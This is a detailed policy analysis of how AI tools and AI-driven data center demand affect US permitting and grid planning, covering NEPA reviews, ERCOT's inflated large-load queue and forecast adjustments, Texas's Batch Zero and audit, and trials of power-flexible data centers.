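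Interior officials used a review completed for a solar power facility to approve a data center in Nevada, the first approved on federal land. An Interior appeals board put the approval on hold because environmental groups were likely to show that this violated NEPA, according to Law360's *Interior Board Stays BLM Data Center Approval In Nevada*. The legal problem was the reuse of an old review, whether or not AI was involved, but a search tool that finds past reviews in seconds makes it more tempting to reuse one that doesn't fit. The ruling could affect other projects, since the administration was considering 12 data centers on public lands (Zhang 2026, *There Are 0 Data Centers on Public Lands*).

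A small increase in legal risk can cancel out the time AI saves. Suppose AI saves three months of drafting, and losing in court adds two years. If AI errors raised the chance of losing by 12.5 percentage points, the expected delay would equal the time saved. AI could also reduce legal risk and defensive work by finding a missing alternative or an outdated study before publication. Given Bagley's account of where the costs come from, this might be more valuable than faster drafting, but none of the PermitAI tests measured it.

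### Cheaper objections and local votes

AI almost certainly makes objections easier to write. A resident who once had to read hundreds of pages can now ask a chatbot to find the weak points and draft a letter. Raab and colleagues say that the volume of public comments is growing and that commenters now use generative AI, but they do not estimate how much of the growth comes from AI. PermitAI's EngageNEPA could add to the volume because it helps people find out where they can comment.

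The effect on agencies depends on how many different points the letters make. Staff can answer 5,000 copies of the same letter with one response, but if AI helps people write 5,000 letters with different substantive points, the agency has far more to answer. If sorting time per letter falls by 94 percent, the number of letters would have to grow about 17-fold before sorting took as long as it does now. If it falls by 44 percent, the number would have to grow about 1.8-fold.

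Local opposition to data centers doesn't depend on AI-written letters. *The AI Boom Comes for America's Public Lands* (Our Public Lands & Waters, 2026) reports an Economist/YouGov poll from late August 2026 in which 51 percent of Americans thought new data centers were bad for the country and 20 percent thought they were good. Nearly two-thirds opposed building one in their own community. In *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them*, the think tank ITIF lists higher electricity bills and strained water supplies among the common worries. It argues that better pricing and water rules could address many of them.

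Such opposition can stop a project, and some lawmakers have proposed moratoriums. A developer can use AI to prepare a zoning application in a day instead of a month, but council members still answer to their voters. Lower bills for residents or less water use would probably sway the council's vote more than a better application. A quick, polished application might even make residents more suspicious if they felt the developer was rushing them.

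### How much permitting time AI can reach

Suppose an impact statement takes 24 months: 10 for drafting, 8 for field studies and consultation, 4 for public comments and 2 for the final decision. If AI cuts drafting time by 15 percent and nearly eliminates a month spent sorting comments, it saves about two and a half months, or 10 percent. If better models cut drafting time in half, the total saving would be about six months, or 25 percent. The actual saving would often be smaller because the stages overlap, and an agency could use the time saved on drafting to write a longer, more defensive document.

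Saving two and a half to six months would shorten a power plant's five-year path from connection request to operation by 4 to 10 percent, provided nothing else delayed it. PermitAI would not directly save time for a data center that needs no federal review. Agencies could also save staff time on categorical exclusions, which make up most reviews. That could matter as agencies lose staff, even if it mainly keeps reviews from getting slower.

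Changes in the law will make AI's effect hard to measure. In February 2026, the Interior Department rescinded more than 80 percent of its NEPA regulations, according to Columbia Law School's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations*. A pending bill would set enforceable deadlines for agencies and cut the time for filing a NEPA lawsuit from six years to 150 days. In *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, Bookbinder (2026), who opposes the bill, thinks the shorter filing period would matter little because project opponents already sue quickly. Bagley also expects little from time limits and more from reforms that reduce the fear of losing in court.

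## Load forecasts for data centers and the surge of requests in Texas

A load forecast is an estimate of how much electricity customers will need in future years. Utilities use it to decide which lines and substations to build. In Texas, data center developers have asked for several times as much power as the whole state has ever used at once, so the forecast depends mainly on how many of those projects planners expect to be built. Developers will probably never build most of them, and the time engineers spend studying those leaves less time for projects that are ready.

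### Requests for 474 gigawatts

Large-load requests to ERCOT grew from 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to about 226 in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. They passed 410 gigawatts by early April 2026, after the Dallas utility Oncor submitted a wave of requests (RTO Insider, *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW*, 2026). In June, ERCOT (2026) counted more than 438 gigawatts, nearly 90 percent of it from data centers. The latest total is 474 gigawatts (Walton, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*, 2026).

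| Date | Requests | Record peak demand at the time | Requests compared with record |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 63 GW | 85.5 GW | 0.7 times |
| November 2025 | 226 GW | 85.5 GW | 2.6 times |
| June 2026 | 438 GW | 85.5 GW | 5.1 times |
| August 2026 | 474 GW | 91.1 GW | 5.2 times |

Electricity demand reached a record 91,134 megawatts on July 22, 2026, according to the preliminary count in a monthly overview from ERCOT (2026). ERCOT dates the previous record to August 2023.

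Most of the requested capacity is at a very early stage. ERCOT (2026) listed 445.8 gigawatts of requests in its report for April. Of that total, 321 gigawatts, or 72 percent, came from projects with no studies submitted. Another 93.7 gigawatts were under review, and 22 had met the study requirements. Only 9.1 gigawatts had permission to switch on, and 3.2 of those were not yet operating.

Even projects approved to switch on use much less power than they requested. By July, ERCOT had approved projects totaling 9,456 megawatts. The highest demand it recorded from each site that month added up to 4,370 megawatts, or 46 percent of the approved amount. Some of these sites were still installing equipment, so the share should rise.

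### Why one data center can appear several times

A company planning one campus often doesn't know which utility can serve it first, so it can apply to several, keep the quickest offer and drop the others. Different companies may also request power for the same customer. If a cloud company asks three developers to compete for a 1-gigawatt contract, each may request 1 gigawatt for its own site, and the requests will add up to 3 gigawatts for a single data center. A landowner with no customer also has a reason to apply, because a place in line can raise the price of the land.

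Matthew Boms, who leads the Texas Advanced Energy Business Alliance, told Cobler (2026), in *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*, that a company only had to fill out an information form to get in line. Long waits add to the surge of requests because a developer that wants power in 2030 has good reason to file in 2026, before it has land, money or a customer.

ERCOT hired the consulting firm DNV to make an independent forecast of data center demand. *Predicting the Unpredictable*, by Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues, describes the forecast, which used a commercial database of data center projects. In July 2025 the database listed 29.3 gigawatts in planning or under construction in ERCOT's region. That November, data centers accounted for about 77 percent of connection requests, or some 174 gigawatts, about six times the database's total. Some real projects were probably still secret,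 but secrecy is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Rosenberg and colleagues also investigated 40 of the 244 requests in a log, using sources such as permits, satellite images and local news. They concluded that those 40 included most of the viable projects in the log.

### From requests to a forecast

A planner can turn requests into a forecast with one formula:

**Expected demand = requested power × (1 − share of duplicates) × chance of being built × share actually drawn**

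The planner then moves the result later by the usual delay. Here is the calculation for 10,000 megawatts of requests, when 40 percent are duplicates, developers build half of the remaining projects, and the finished data centers draw 70 percent of what they asked for:

| Step | Multiply by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Requested power | | 10,000 MW |
| Remove duplicates | 0.6 | 6,000 MW |
| Keep what developers will build | 0.5 | 3,000 MW |
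| Count what the sites will draw | 0.7 | 2,100 MW |

If the requests list a 2029 start and projects usually run a year late, the 2,100 megawatts belong in the 2030 forecast. A large campus also fills up in stages, so a careful planner would spread its demand over several years.

Changes in the assumptions have a large combined effect because the forecast multiplies them together. If 20 percent of the requests are duplicates, the remaining projects have a 60 percent chance of construction, and the completed sites draw 80 percent of the power they requested, the forecast is 3,840 megawatts. If those figures are 60, 30 and 60 percent, the forecast for the same requests is 720 megawatts.

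The planner must also avoid correcting for duplicate requests twice. If only 30 percent of past requests led to a data center, that rate already reflects the duplicates among them, so subtracting duplicates again would make the forecast too low.

An average can still be a poor guide for a particular place. Suppose the 10,000 megawatts are ten requests of 1,000 megawatts each, and six are real projects, each with an independent 50 percent chance of being built. The average outcome is three data centers drawing 2,100 megawatts. But there is about an 11 percent chance that developers build five or six, which would draw at least 3,500 megawatts, and an equal chance that they build one or none. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a shortage of chips or a fall in AI investment would affect all six projects. This makes both extremes more likely. The utility also needs to know which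 sites will go ahead so that it can build substations in the right places.

### ERCOT's adjustment factors

A 2023 Texas law, House Bill 5066, greatly increased the demand in the state's forecasts by requiring regulators to consider demand from customers who had not yet signed an agreement. Under the rules that followed, ERCOT had to accept a letter in which a utility officer vouched for such customers. *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes*, by ERCOT executives Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel (2025), reports that the utilities' forecast of data center demand in 2030 rose in one year from 29,614 to 77,965 megawatts. Most of the new demand was backed by officer letters.

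ERCOT responded with three adjustments drawn from experience:

- **Delay.** It moved every new large load back by 180 days. Projects due between 2022 and 2024 had started about 220 days late on average.
- **Share drawn.** It counted 49.8 percent of the power each new data center requested, the share that data centers due in those years had used.
- **Officer letters.** It counted 55.4 percent of demand supported only by a letter. Of the demand due in 2024, that share was in service by February 2025.

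*2025 RTP Load Update* (Haesler, 2025) gives the example of a 100-megawatt data center with only an officer letter, which counts as 100 × 55.4% × 49.8%, or 27.6 megawatts. The version that regulators approved for transmission planning in June 2025 dropped the delay and counted projects with signed contracts in full, so a data center with a contract counted for 3.6 times as much as one of the same size with only a letter.

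These factors could be wrong in either direction. Some of the letter-backed demand missing in February 2025 was probably just late, so the 55.4 percent may be too low. But the factors come from projects planned before the surge, when fewer speculators were filing, so they are more likely to be too high for the requests of 2026.

ERCOT discounted requested loads more heavily when forecasting its own budget. It collects a fee on the electricity that customers use, so an inflated forecast could leave it short of money. It counted only 20 percent of the energy from letter-backed loads and assumed a one-year delay. Vegas and colleagues say they wanted a conservative basis for funding. With the data center discount also applied, 10,000 megawatts of requests would count as the energy of about 1,000 megawatts, compared with 2,760 in the original planning forecast.

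### How the forecasts compare

The utilities' load forecasts for Texas rose again in 2026. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) gives a preliminary peak of 278 gigawatts in 2029 and 368 in 2032. ERCOT's chief executive told its board in June that large loads account for more than 250 gigawatts of the 2032 figure. That number is sometimes confused with the total capacity on the list of requests, which was already much larger.

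| Forecast for ERCOT's region | Year | Peak demand |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities' figures, 2025 | 2031 | 218 GW |
| ERCOT's adjusted planning forecast, 2025 | 2031 | 150–156 GW |
| Utilities' figures, 2026 | 2032 | 368 GW |
| ERCOT's long-term forecast, as reported in September 2026 | 2035 | 154 GW |
| Ascend Analytics, 2026 | 2030 | 120 GW |

According to Utility Dive, ERCOT's general counsel, Chad Seely, told regulators that ERCOT had concerns about using its preliminary forecast of 368 gigawatts for planning. If all 250 gigawatts of large loads in that forecast were data centers with officer letters, ERCOT's 2025 adjustment factors would reduce them to 69 gigawatts and the total to about 187, still twice the record peak demand.

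Limited supplies of power and chips are another reason for doubt. A peak of 368 gigawatts would be about 277 gigawatts above the record. Texas added about 23 gigawatts of generation between 2024 and 2025, according to Latitude Media, and not all of it can run at the peak. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that memory makers can support only about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year worldwide. At that rate, filling the data centers on ERCOT's list would take all the AI servers the world can produce for about 17 years.

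Rosenberg and colleagues found that 54 operating data centers used an average of about 20 percent of their approved power in the first 1,000 days and about 30 percent by 2,000 days. They forecast 42 gigawatts of installed data center capacity in ERCOT's region in 2030 and 48 in 2035. But they expected data centers to make up only 9.2 percent of peak demand in 2035, or about 14 gigawatts if the peak is 154. In April 2025, ERCOT forecast that data centers would reach 27 percent of peak demand by 2030.

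The gap probably exists partly because the sample included cryptocurrency miners, who often shut down when power is expensive. AI data centers tend to run more steadily. EPRI's 75 percent figure for hyperscale sites is likely a better estimate for a finished AI campus, while the lower Texas figures are likely better for a campus in its first years.

In early 2025, PJM forecast that its peak demand would grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 of those gigawatts. In January 2026, it forecast that its summer peak would rise from about 156 gigawatts to about 222 in 2036. PJM relies on utilities to report large new customers but asks for evidence, such as a signed service contract or a commitment to pay for construction. It weighs this evidence most heavily when forecasting the near-term years, which determine how much generation it buys. Stricter vetting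 helped lower the 2026 forecast for the next few years, but the long-term figures remained high.

In a December 2024 report from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Shehabi and colleagues projected that US data centers would use 325 to 580 terawatt-hours in 2028, up from 176 in 2023. That is an average of 37 to 66 gigawatts. Assuming data centers run at half their capacity on average, they estimated that 74 to 132 gigawatts of capacity would be needed. They based the projection on shipments of servers and chips rather than connection requests. Developers can request power for the same chips in several places, but those duplicate requests do not inflate this projection because each chip is counted once. The projection is still uncertain because nobody knows how many chips companies will buy.

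Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) added up utilities' forecasts and found that expected five-year growth in peak demand had risen from 24 to 166 gigawatts in three years. Data centers accounted for about 55 percent of the 166 gigawatts, or 91 gigawatts. The consulting firm London Economics International compared such forecasts with chip production in 2025 and found that they would require more than 90 percent of the world's new chip supply to go to the United States. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposes many new gas plants, paid for that study, but its method is sound and its finding is consistent with the memory limits that the IEA describes.

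Peak demand in Texas of 110 to 150 gigawatts in the early 2030s looks much more plausible than 368 gigawatts. Even reaching 110 gigawatts would require more growth in about five years than the state has seen since 2023.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have greatly overestimated computing's electricity use before. A 1999 *Forbes* article by Peter Huber and Mark Mills suggested that the digital economy could use half of US electricity within a decade. Researchers at Berkeley Lab found that the estimates behind it overstated the internet's electricity use about eightfold.

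In 2007 the Environmental Protection Agency projected that US data centers' annual electricity use would rise from 61 terawatt-hours in 2006 to more than 100 in 2011 if trends continued. Berkeley Lab later estimated that they used about 70 terawatt-hours in 2014. Companies had moved work from small server rooms to efficient cloud data centers, and the 2008 recession had slowed equipment purchases. Worldwide, Masanet and colleagues (2020) found that data centers' computing output grew more than sixfold between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose only about 6 percent.

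Earlier forecasts had been too high, but later ones were too low. In 2016 Berkeley Lab projected that data centers would use 73 terawatt-hours in 2020. By its later estimates, they passed that level in 2018 and reached 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, as companies bought power-hungry AI chips. A planner who had learned from the earlier mistakes to expect flat demand would have badly underestimated this growth.

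Short-term forecasts are much more accurate. ERCOT expected demand to peak at about 92,200 megawatts in summer 2026, according to Axios' *Texas grid braces for record summer demand* (2026). The July record was about 1 percent below that. ERCOT could see which large customers were about to switch on that summer, while a forecast for 2032 includes projects that don't yet have land.

### Who pays when a forecast is wrong

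If a forecast is too high, utilities may build lines that too few customers use. For example, a utility might build $600 million of lines and substations for 2,000 megawatts of data centers, at a cost of $60 million a year to pay off and maintain. If only 700 megawatts of data centers connect and they pay the planned rate per megawatt, they would cover $21 million a year. Other customers or the utility's shareholders would have to pay the remaining $39 million. Regulators usually let utilities recover the cost of investments they approved, so customers would probably pay most of it.

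In July 2026, ERCOT counted about $55.5 billion of transmission projects in engineering, routing, licensing or construction. Texas spreads the cost of high-voltage lines across all customers, mainly according to their use during four summer peaks. A data center that cuts its demand in those hours can avoid much of the charge, even though the utility built lines to serve its full demand.

In PJM, a high forecast raises bills before anything is built. PJM holds auctions to secure enough power plants to meet expected peak demand, and a higher forecast raises the price paid to all plants, including old ones. Its independent market monitor attributed $23.1 billion, nearly half the total cost of three recent auctions, to existing and expected data centers.

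A forecast that is too low causes shortages. Wholesale prices rise for everyone, the risk of blackouts grows, and data centers wait for lines that take years to build. AI companies lose more from a low forecast than a high one, because a year's delay can waste billions of dollars' worth of chips, while a forecast that is too high leaves them with spare lines that other customers partly pay for. Developers and utilities therefore have reasons to prefer high forecasts, while households have reasons to prefer low ones.

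### Senate Bill 6

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025 to make large-load connections more orderly and protect other customers from unfair costs. It requires customers of 75 megawatts or more to show that they control their site, pay at least $100,000 for a first study and provide financial security. The fee may discourage a landowner who has no customer for the site, but not the developer of a 1-gigawatt campus, who expects to spend $40 billion or more.

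The law also requires developers to disclose similar requests elsewhere that could lead them to change or withdraw the current one. This should expose a company that has filed for the same campus with two Texas utilities. The requirement works less well when three developers compete for one customer, because each can truthfully say it has made only one request. ERCOT would have to compare the names of the intended customers to catch this. Software could do that quickly, but only if developers have to name the customer.

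In an emergency, ERCOT can order large customers that connect after 2025 to cut their demand or switch to backup generators. ERCOT (2026) reports that it has been building a system to manage these orders. The orders should have little effect on AI companies if emergencies are rare. A data center that had to shut down for 20 hours a year would lose about 0.2 percent of its computing time, plus the time needed to restart. The rule reduces the risk of blackouts for other customers, but it doesn't add to the power supply on ordinary days.

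Senate Bill 6 was also meant to improve forecasts, yet it contributed to the 368-gigawatt figure. Utility Dive reports that lawmakers, through the bill, directed ERCOT to include the utilities' data on large loads. Better disclosure improves a forecast only if planners can use it to discount weak projects.

### The group study that Texas approved

ERCOT designed its old process for 40 to 50 large loads at a time, but it received 225 new requests in 2025 by November 18, according to Utility Dive. Engineers studied the requests one by one, and each new project nearby could change the flows on the same lines and make an earlier study out of date. ERCOT (2025) blamed repeated restudies, a growing backlog and poor coordination among transmission companies for longer waits. New requests were enough to cause restudies in Texas, whereas withdrawals cause most of them in power plant queues.

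On June 18, 2026, the Public Utility Commission of Texas approved a process for studying large loads together. ERCOT calls the first group Batch Zero and says it is the first US grid operator to allocate capacity to large users this way. It places each project in one of three classes:

- **Base load** covers projects that had already passed a qualifying study or met other advanced criteria. ERCOT preserves the capacity those projects received through earlier work.
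- **Studied load** covers projects partway through the process. Depending on what the grid can support, a project may get all the power it asked for, part of it, or nothing until a later group.
- **Excluded load** has to wait for a later study.

ERCOT then models all eligible projects at once, divides the available capacity among them and plans the necessary upgrades. Developers who bring their own generation, or who let ERCOT reduce their demand when nearby lines are full, may be able to draw more power or connect sooner.

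| Step in Batch Zero | Date |
|---|---|
| Deadline for qualifying studies | July 10, 2026 |
| Conditional classes | September 3, 2026, instead of August 7 |
| Verification report due | December 10, 2026 |
| Study results due | April 9, 2027 |
| Planned deadline for developers to commit | June 2027 |
| Final transmission plan | Fall 2027 |

The entry rules appear to have removed most of the requests. Oncor had 312 gigawatts of large-load requests at the end of September but submitted only 45 to Batch Zero, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026). ERCOT provisionally placed 24 of those gigawatts in the base load class and 21 in the studied class. The 45 gigawatts still exceed Oncor's record peak of 33.3, so the group almost certainly contains projects that developers will shrink, delay or cancel.

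A firm place in Batch Zero is valuable, so developers have reason to contest decisions about it. The law firm Baker Botts (2026) warned that developers had only three business days to dispute some classifications. In late July, ERCOT also received 41 requests for exceptions to the entry rules, more than half from developers who lacked a qualifying study. ERCOT did not plan to advance most of the requests.

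ERCOT uses Batch Zero for its load forecast as well as its study plan. It had asked regulators to let it replace the utilities' large-load figures with the projects in that group. This is better than applying one historical discount to every request, because it considers the evidence for each project. But it could leave out real projects that develop quickly and enter a later group, so a forecast for the 2030s still needs some allowance for them.

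### The governor's audit

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the commission to audit every data center in the connection process. ERCOT postponed the final classes and stopped giving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on. ERCOT (2026) told the commission that the pause affected 17 projects expected by the end of the year. They had finished every other step and planned to use a combined 6,608 megawatts within five years.

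ERCOT asks for different evidence depending on a project's class. It can request a deed or lease, purchase orders for equipment that takes 18 months or more to arrive, construction contracts, proof of payment, and a contract with the company that will use the power. It may also inspect sites that expect to start before April 2027. Developers can explain inconsistencies, but ERCOT will disqualify projects that fail the audit or do not respond. It aims to finish the audit by December, according to *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026).

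Projects between 25 and 75 megawatts can continue to connect during the pause. In April, there were 157 data centers and crypto mines in this range, totaling 8,766 megawatts. A developer might try to avoid the pause by dividing a 200-megawatt campus into three smaller requests. ERCOT is also asking projects in this range for information, which may help it detect such divisions.

The audit should make the list more credible, but it held up finished projects for at least four months. Those projects were waiting for a political decision, so faster studies would not have helped them.

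Automation could help more with the technical data. Developers have to submit a model of how their equipment behaves during grid disturbances. Of the 290 models ERCOT had reviewed by August, only about 18 percent were acceptable the first time, and ERCOT missed its deadline for checking the rest. Software that found errors before submission could save a round of corrections, which developers get 24 days to make.

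### Whether faster studies invite more requests

Faster studies could attract more requests. If a developer can learn within a month what it would cost to connect at ten sites, it may submit requests for all ten. AI could also increase requests by making the forms and technical models cheaper to prepare.

The effect of faster studies on waiting times depends on how many more requests developers submit in response. Suppose engineers can study 150 requests a year and 225 arrive, so the backlog grows by 75 a year. If ERCOT's machine-learning project with MIT doubled the number engineers could study to 300, the backlog would shrink by 75 a year. But if faster studies also raised the number of requests to 350, the backlog would grow by 50 a year.

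Faster answers could also reduce the number of requests. When an answer takes years, a developer files early to protect its place. If it could get a reliable answer within six months, it could wait until it had a site and a customer. Requests in Texas rose sevenfold while the process was slow, so speed can't have been the main reason developers filed. Strong demand for AI, the low cost of filing and the fear of losing a place explain the increase better.

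Faster studies will therefore probably bring in many more requests where filing stays cheap, and far fewer where developers must first risk substantial money. PJM's entry rules removed many power plant projects before its first reformed study began. Texas will have a similar test in June 2027, when Batch Zero developers must prove control of their sites and post financial security. By then they will know how much power ERCOT can give them, so their choices should show how many of the projects they intend to build.

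## Faster connections for data centers that can cut their demand

A data center that agrees to use less power in the few hours when the grid is full can sometimes connect years before the utility finishes its upgrades. Software can help predict those hours and can slow or move computing work when they arrive. Trials in 2025 and 2026 showed that AI chips can cut their power quickly and reliably, but the trials used only small clusters. Few large data centers are known to have connected sooner this way.

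### Why grids have room in most hours

Utilities build the grid for the highest demand they expect, which may come on a single very hot afternoon or very cold morning. Much of the equipment is partly idle for the rest of the year. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), found that average demand in 22 US grid areas was 53 percent of peak demand.

Planners usually assume that a new data center will draw its full power in every hour, even at peak demand with a major line out of service. This assumption leads to many of the upgrades that data centers wait for. A customer with non-firm service agrees to cut its demand when the grid is short of capacity, so the utility can connect it before building the upgrades. In Britain, however, a non-firm customer can lose its entire supply during faults or heavy demand, usually without compensation, according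 to Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius' *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026).

A data center can also cut its demand on the grid by switching to batteries or its own generators while keeping every chip running.

### A 500-megawatt example

Suppose the lines into an area can safely deliver 3,000 megawatts even if one of them fails, and existing customers use 2,800 at the yearly peak. That leaves 200 megawatts. A 500-megawatt data center that wants firm service must wait for another 300 megawatts of line capacity, but it could already run at full power whenever other customers use 2,500 megawatts or less.

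| Other customers' demand | Hours per year | Power left for the data center | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 MW or less | 8,665 | 500 MW | None |
| 2,600 MW | 60 | 400 MW | 100 MW |
| 2,700 MW | 25 | 300 MW | 200 MW |
| 2,800 MW | 10 | 200 MW | 300 MW |

The data center must cut its demand during 95 hours of the year, or about 1 percent of the time. Because most of the cuts are partial, they add up to 14,000 megawatt-hours, or 0.3 percent of the energy it would use at full power all year. The 95 hours are invented but realistic, because Norris and colleagues' results imply that demand comes within about 10 percent of its peak in roughly 85 hours of an average year.

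The spare capacity runs out quickly, though. If a second 500-megawatt data center connected, both could run at full power only when other customers used 2,000 megawatts or less, which is 71 percent of their peak. In the same Duke results, demand exceeds that level for roughly 1,800 hours a year. The first flexible data center in an area therefore gets much better terms than the second, unless the utility builds the upgrades in the meantime.

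### Six sites in PJM's region

In *Flexible Data Centers*, Brancucci, Cutler and Jenkins (2025) used real grid data from a utility in PJM's region to study a 500-megawatt data center at six possible sites, one at a time. Only two of the six sites had enough line capacity.

| Site | Firm power available | Hours of cuts per year | Largest cut | Longest event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koala | 326 MW | 7 | 109 MW | 4 hours |
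| Whale | 322 MW | 11 | 113 MW | 4 hours |
| Pony | 314 MW | 13 | 121 MW | 5 hours |
| Hare | 154 MW | 35 | 281 MW | 16 hours |

The largest cuts are smaller than the missing capacity because the study assumes that a 500-megawatt data center never draws more than about 435 megawatts. Generation shortages would add about 32 hours of cuts a year, mostly in extreme weather.

Brancucci and colleagues conclude that a flexible data center could reach full power in about two years, three to five years sooner than one that waits for firm service. That timing comes mostly from their assumptions that a data center takes two years to build and major line upgrades take five to seven. Their modeling itself shows that these sites could run until the upgrades are finished by cutting demand for relatively few hours.

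PJM is also short of power plants, which flexibility about line limits does not fix, so each data center in the study has to pay for new generating capacity too. It could contract for perhaps 2,000 megawatts of solar within two years, but PJM would count that as only 118 megawatts at the peak. At Koala, the data center would also need about 200 megawatts of its own gas generators. The faster path therefore still depends on the queue for power plants and on equipment deliveries.

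Google paid for the study and reviewed it before publication, and Camus, the company that led it, sells software for flexible connections. Yet one result supports a simpler tool, which is to adjust line limits to the actual weather, since wind and cold air let lines carry more. If the utility did this, Hare's 35 hours would fall to three and Koala would need no cuts.

### The Duke University estimate

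Norris and colleagues asked how much new demand the whole country could accept on similar terms. They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 grid areas that cover 95 percent of US peak demand. They added a constant new load to each area and assumed it would cut back whenever total demand would otherwise pass the area's highest past peak for that season. They then increased the new load until the cuts reached a chosen share of the load's yearly energy use.

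| Share of energy cut | New demand that fits | Hours with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

The widely quoted figure of roughly 100 gigawatts comes from the 0.5 percent case. That is about as much as Epoch AI and EPRI projected for AI worldwide in 2030. In that case, PJM would have room for about 18 gigawatts, MISO for 15 and ERCOT for 10. Texas developers have requested 474 gigawatts, so flexibility could serve only a small part of those requests.

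In the 0.5 percent case, the new load would have to be cut during 177 hours a year, by a quarter on average. The cut would be more than 25 percent in about 70 of those hours, and more than half in about 20. Articles about flexible computing often describe this as cutting demand by a quarter for up to 200 hours a year, but a data center that can cut only a quarter of its power would need batteries or generators for the deeper cuts.

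The estimate leaves out transmission limits. The grid as a whole may have spare capacity in an hour when the lines to a particular data center are full, so the true figure could be much lower. The estimate also leaves out the reserve plants that utilities keep beyond their past peaks, and including them would raise the figure. Norris and colleagues call it a first-order estimate and say the country will still need new power plants and lines. Growth in ordinary demand, such as from electric cars, would use up some of the same spare capacity.

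### Whether AI companies would accept the cuts

Data centers have rarely joined demand response programs, which pay customers to use less power at peak times. Their contracts promise uninterrupted service, and the programs typically pay $30 to $50 a year per kilowatt, which is trivial next to the cost of delaying a new AI model. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies therefore have no incentive to offer the flexibility that the Duke estimate assumes.

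In the worked example, the owner of a data center that already has firm service would roughly break even by promising to cut demand, and would take on extra risk. A promise to cut 300 megawatts would earn $9 million to $15 million a year. Brancucci and colleagues use a typical revenue of $8 million a year per megawatt, or $4 billion for the whole site, so losing 0.3 percent of the computing would cost about $13 million.

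For a data center still waiting to connect, the reward for cutting demand is a faster connection. Starting one year sooner would bring in about $4 billion in revenue, some 300 times the yearly cost of the cuts. Brancucci and colleagues find that their full package of batteries, generators and new capacity, which costs $1.2 billion to $1.4 billion over its lifetime, pays for itself if it gets the data center connected at least two years sooner.

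Cutting demand is harder during large training runs, because tens of thousands of chips work in step and slowing some of them can hold up the rest. But even stopping the whole run for all 95 hours would lose only about 1 percent of the year's computing time, plus the time to restart. The incentive objection is therefore much weaker for new connections than for existing ones.

A harder problem comes once the data center is running, because its owner gains by ignoring a request to cut demand, so the utility needs a promise it can enforce. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* proposes giving the customer a faster or larger connection in return for a mandatory plan for cuts that the grid operator can verify. Its author, Arushi Sharma Frank, also advises Emerald AI, a company that sells software for flexible data centers. She says that planners will not grant service based on flexibility they cannot verify,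 and that data center operators often lack the data to prove how their sites will behave. Trials can supply some of that data.

### How software lowers a data center's power

The grid operator sends Emerald AI's program, Conductor, a signal that specifies how much power to cut, when the cut starts, how long it lasts, and how fast power must fall and recover. Conductor predicts how much power each computing job would save if slowed or stopped, chooses a combination that meets the target, and checks the result against power readings.

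The least disruptive method is a power cap, which makes each chip run at a lower voltage and frequency. A mild cap often reduces power with little loss of speed. Conductor can also pause a training job after saving its progress, or let it continue on fewer chips. Work that cannot wait, such as answering a user's question, can go to a data center in another region.

Customers have to say in advance how much slowdown they can accept. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, Emerald AI sorted jobs into four groups that allowed slowdowns of 0, 10, 25 or 50 percent over three to six hours. One mix of jobs ran on 32 machines, of which 14 allowed no slowdown, 4 allowed 25 percent and 14 allowed 50 percent. Under these limits, the cluster could lose up to a quarter of its work. If power fell only in proportion to work, a 25 percent power cut would use up that whole allowance. Power caps leave some margin because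 power usually falls faster than speed.

### The field trials of 2025 and 2026

| Trial | Size | Power cut | Effect on computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, May 2025 | 256 chips | 25% for 3 hours | All jobs stayed within their allowed slowdowns |
| London, December 2025 | 96 chips, 130 kW | 30% in about 40 seconds; 10–40% for 2 to 10 hours | Top-priority jobs kept 98.8% of normal performance |
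| Virginia to Illinois, reported June 2026 | 80 chips at each site, 60 kW each | Power limit in Virginia for 3 hours | 10% of requests moved; first words of replies in Virginia came about 0.03 seconds later |

*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) reports 33 experiments in Phoenix with 212 jobs. Two of the experiments were timed to local utilities' actual demand peaks, and the utilities set the requirements. Conductor met every target, but the team had measured each job's power use beforehand, which would be harder in a busy commercial data center.

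The London trial was a tougher test. Over five days, the British grid company National Grid and EPRI sent 22 requests to cut power, some without warning, and Conductor had no advance information on when jobs would start or finish. One request simulated the sudden loss of two power plants in 2019, and another simulated the surge in demand when football viewers switch on their kettles. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cluster met all of its more than 200 power targets.

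The 98.8 percent figure probably overstates how well the method works. It covers only the top-priority jobs, and it appears to come from a ten-hour test with a cut of only 10 percent. The method's main drawback is delay, most of which fell on lower-priority jobs. In the Virginia trial, a testing program generated the requests, so no customers experienced the longer wait.

Emerald AI's staff wrote most of both papers, and National Grid holds a stake in the company through its investment arm. The utilities controlled the signals, which makes the results more credible, but no outside group has repeated them at a large site yet.

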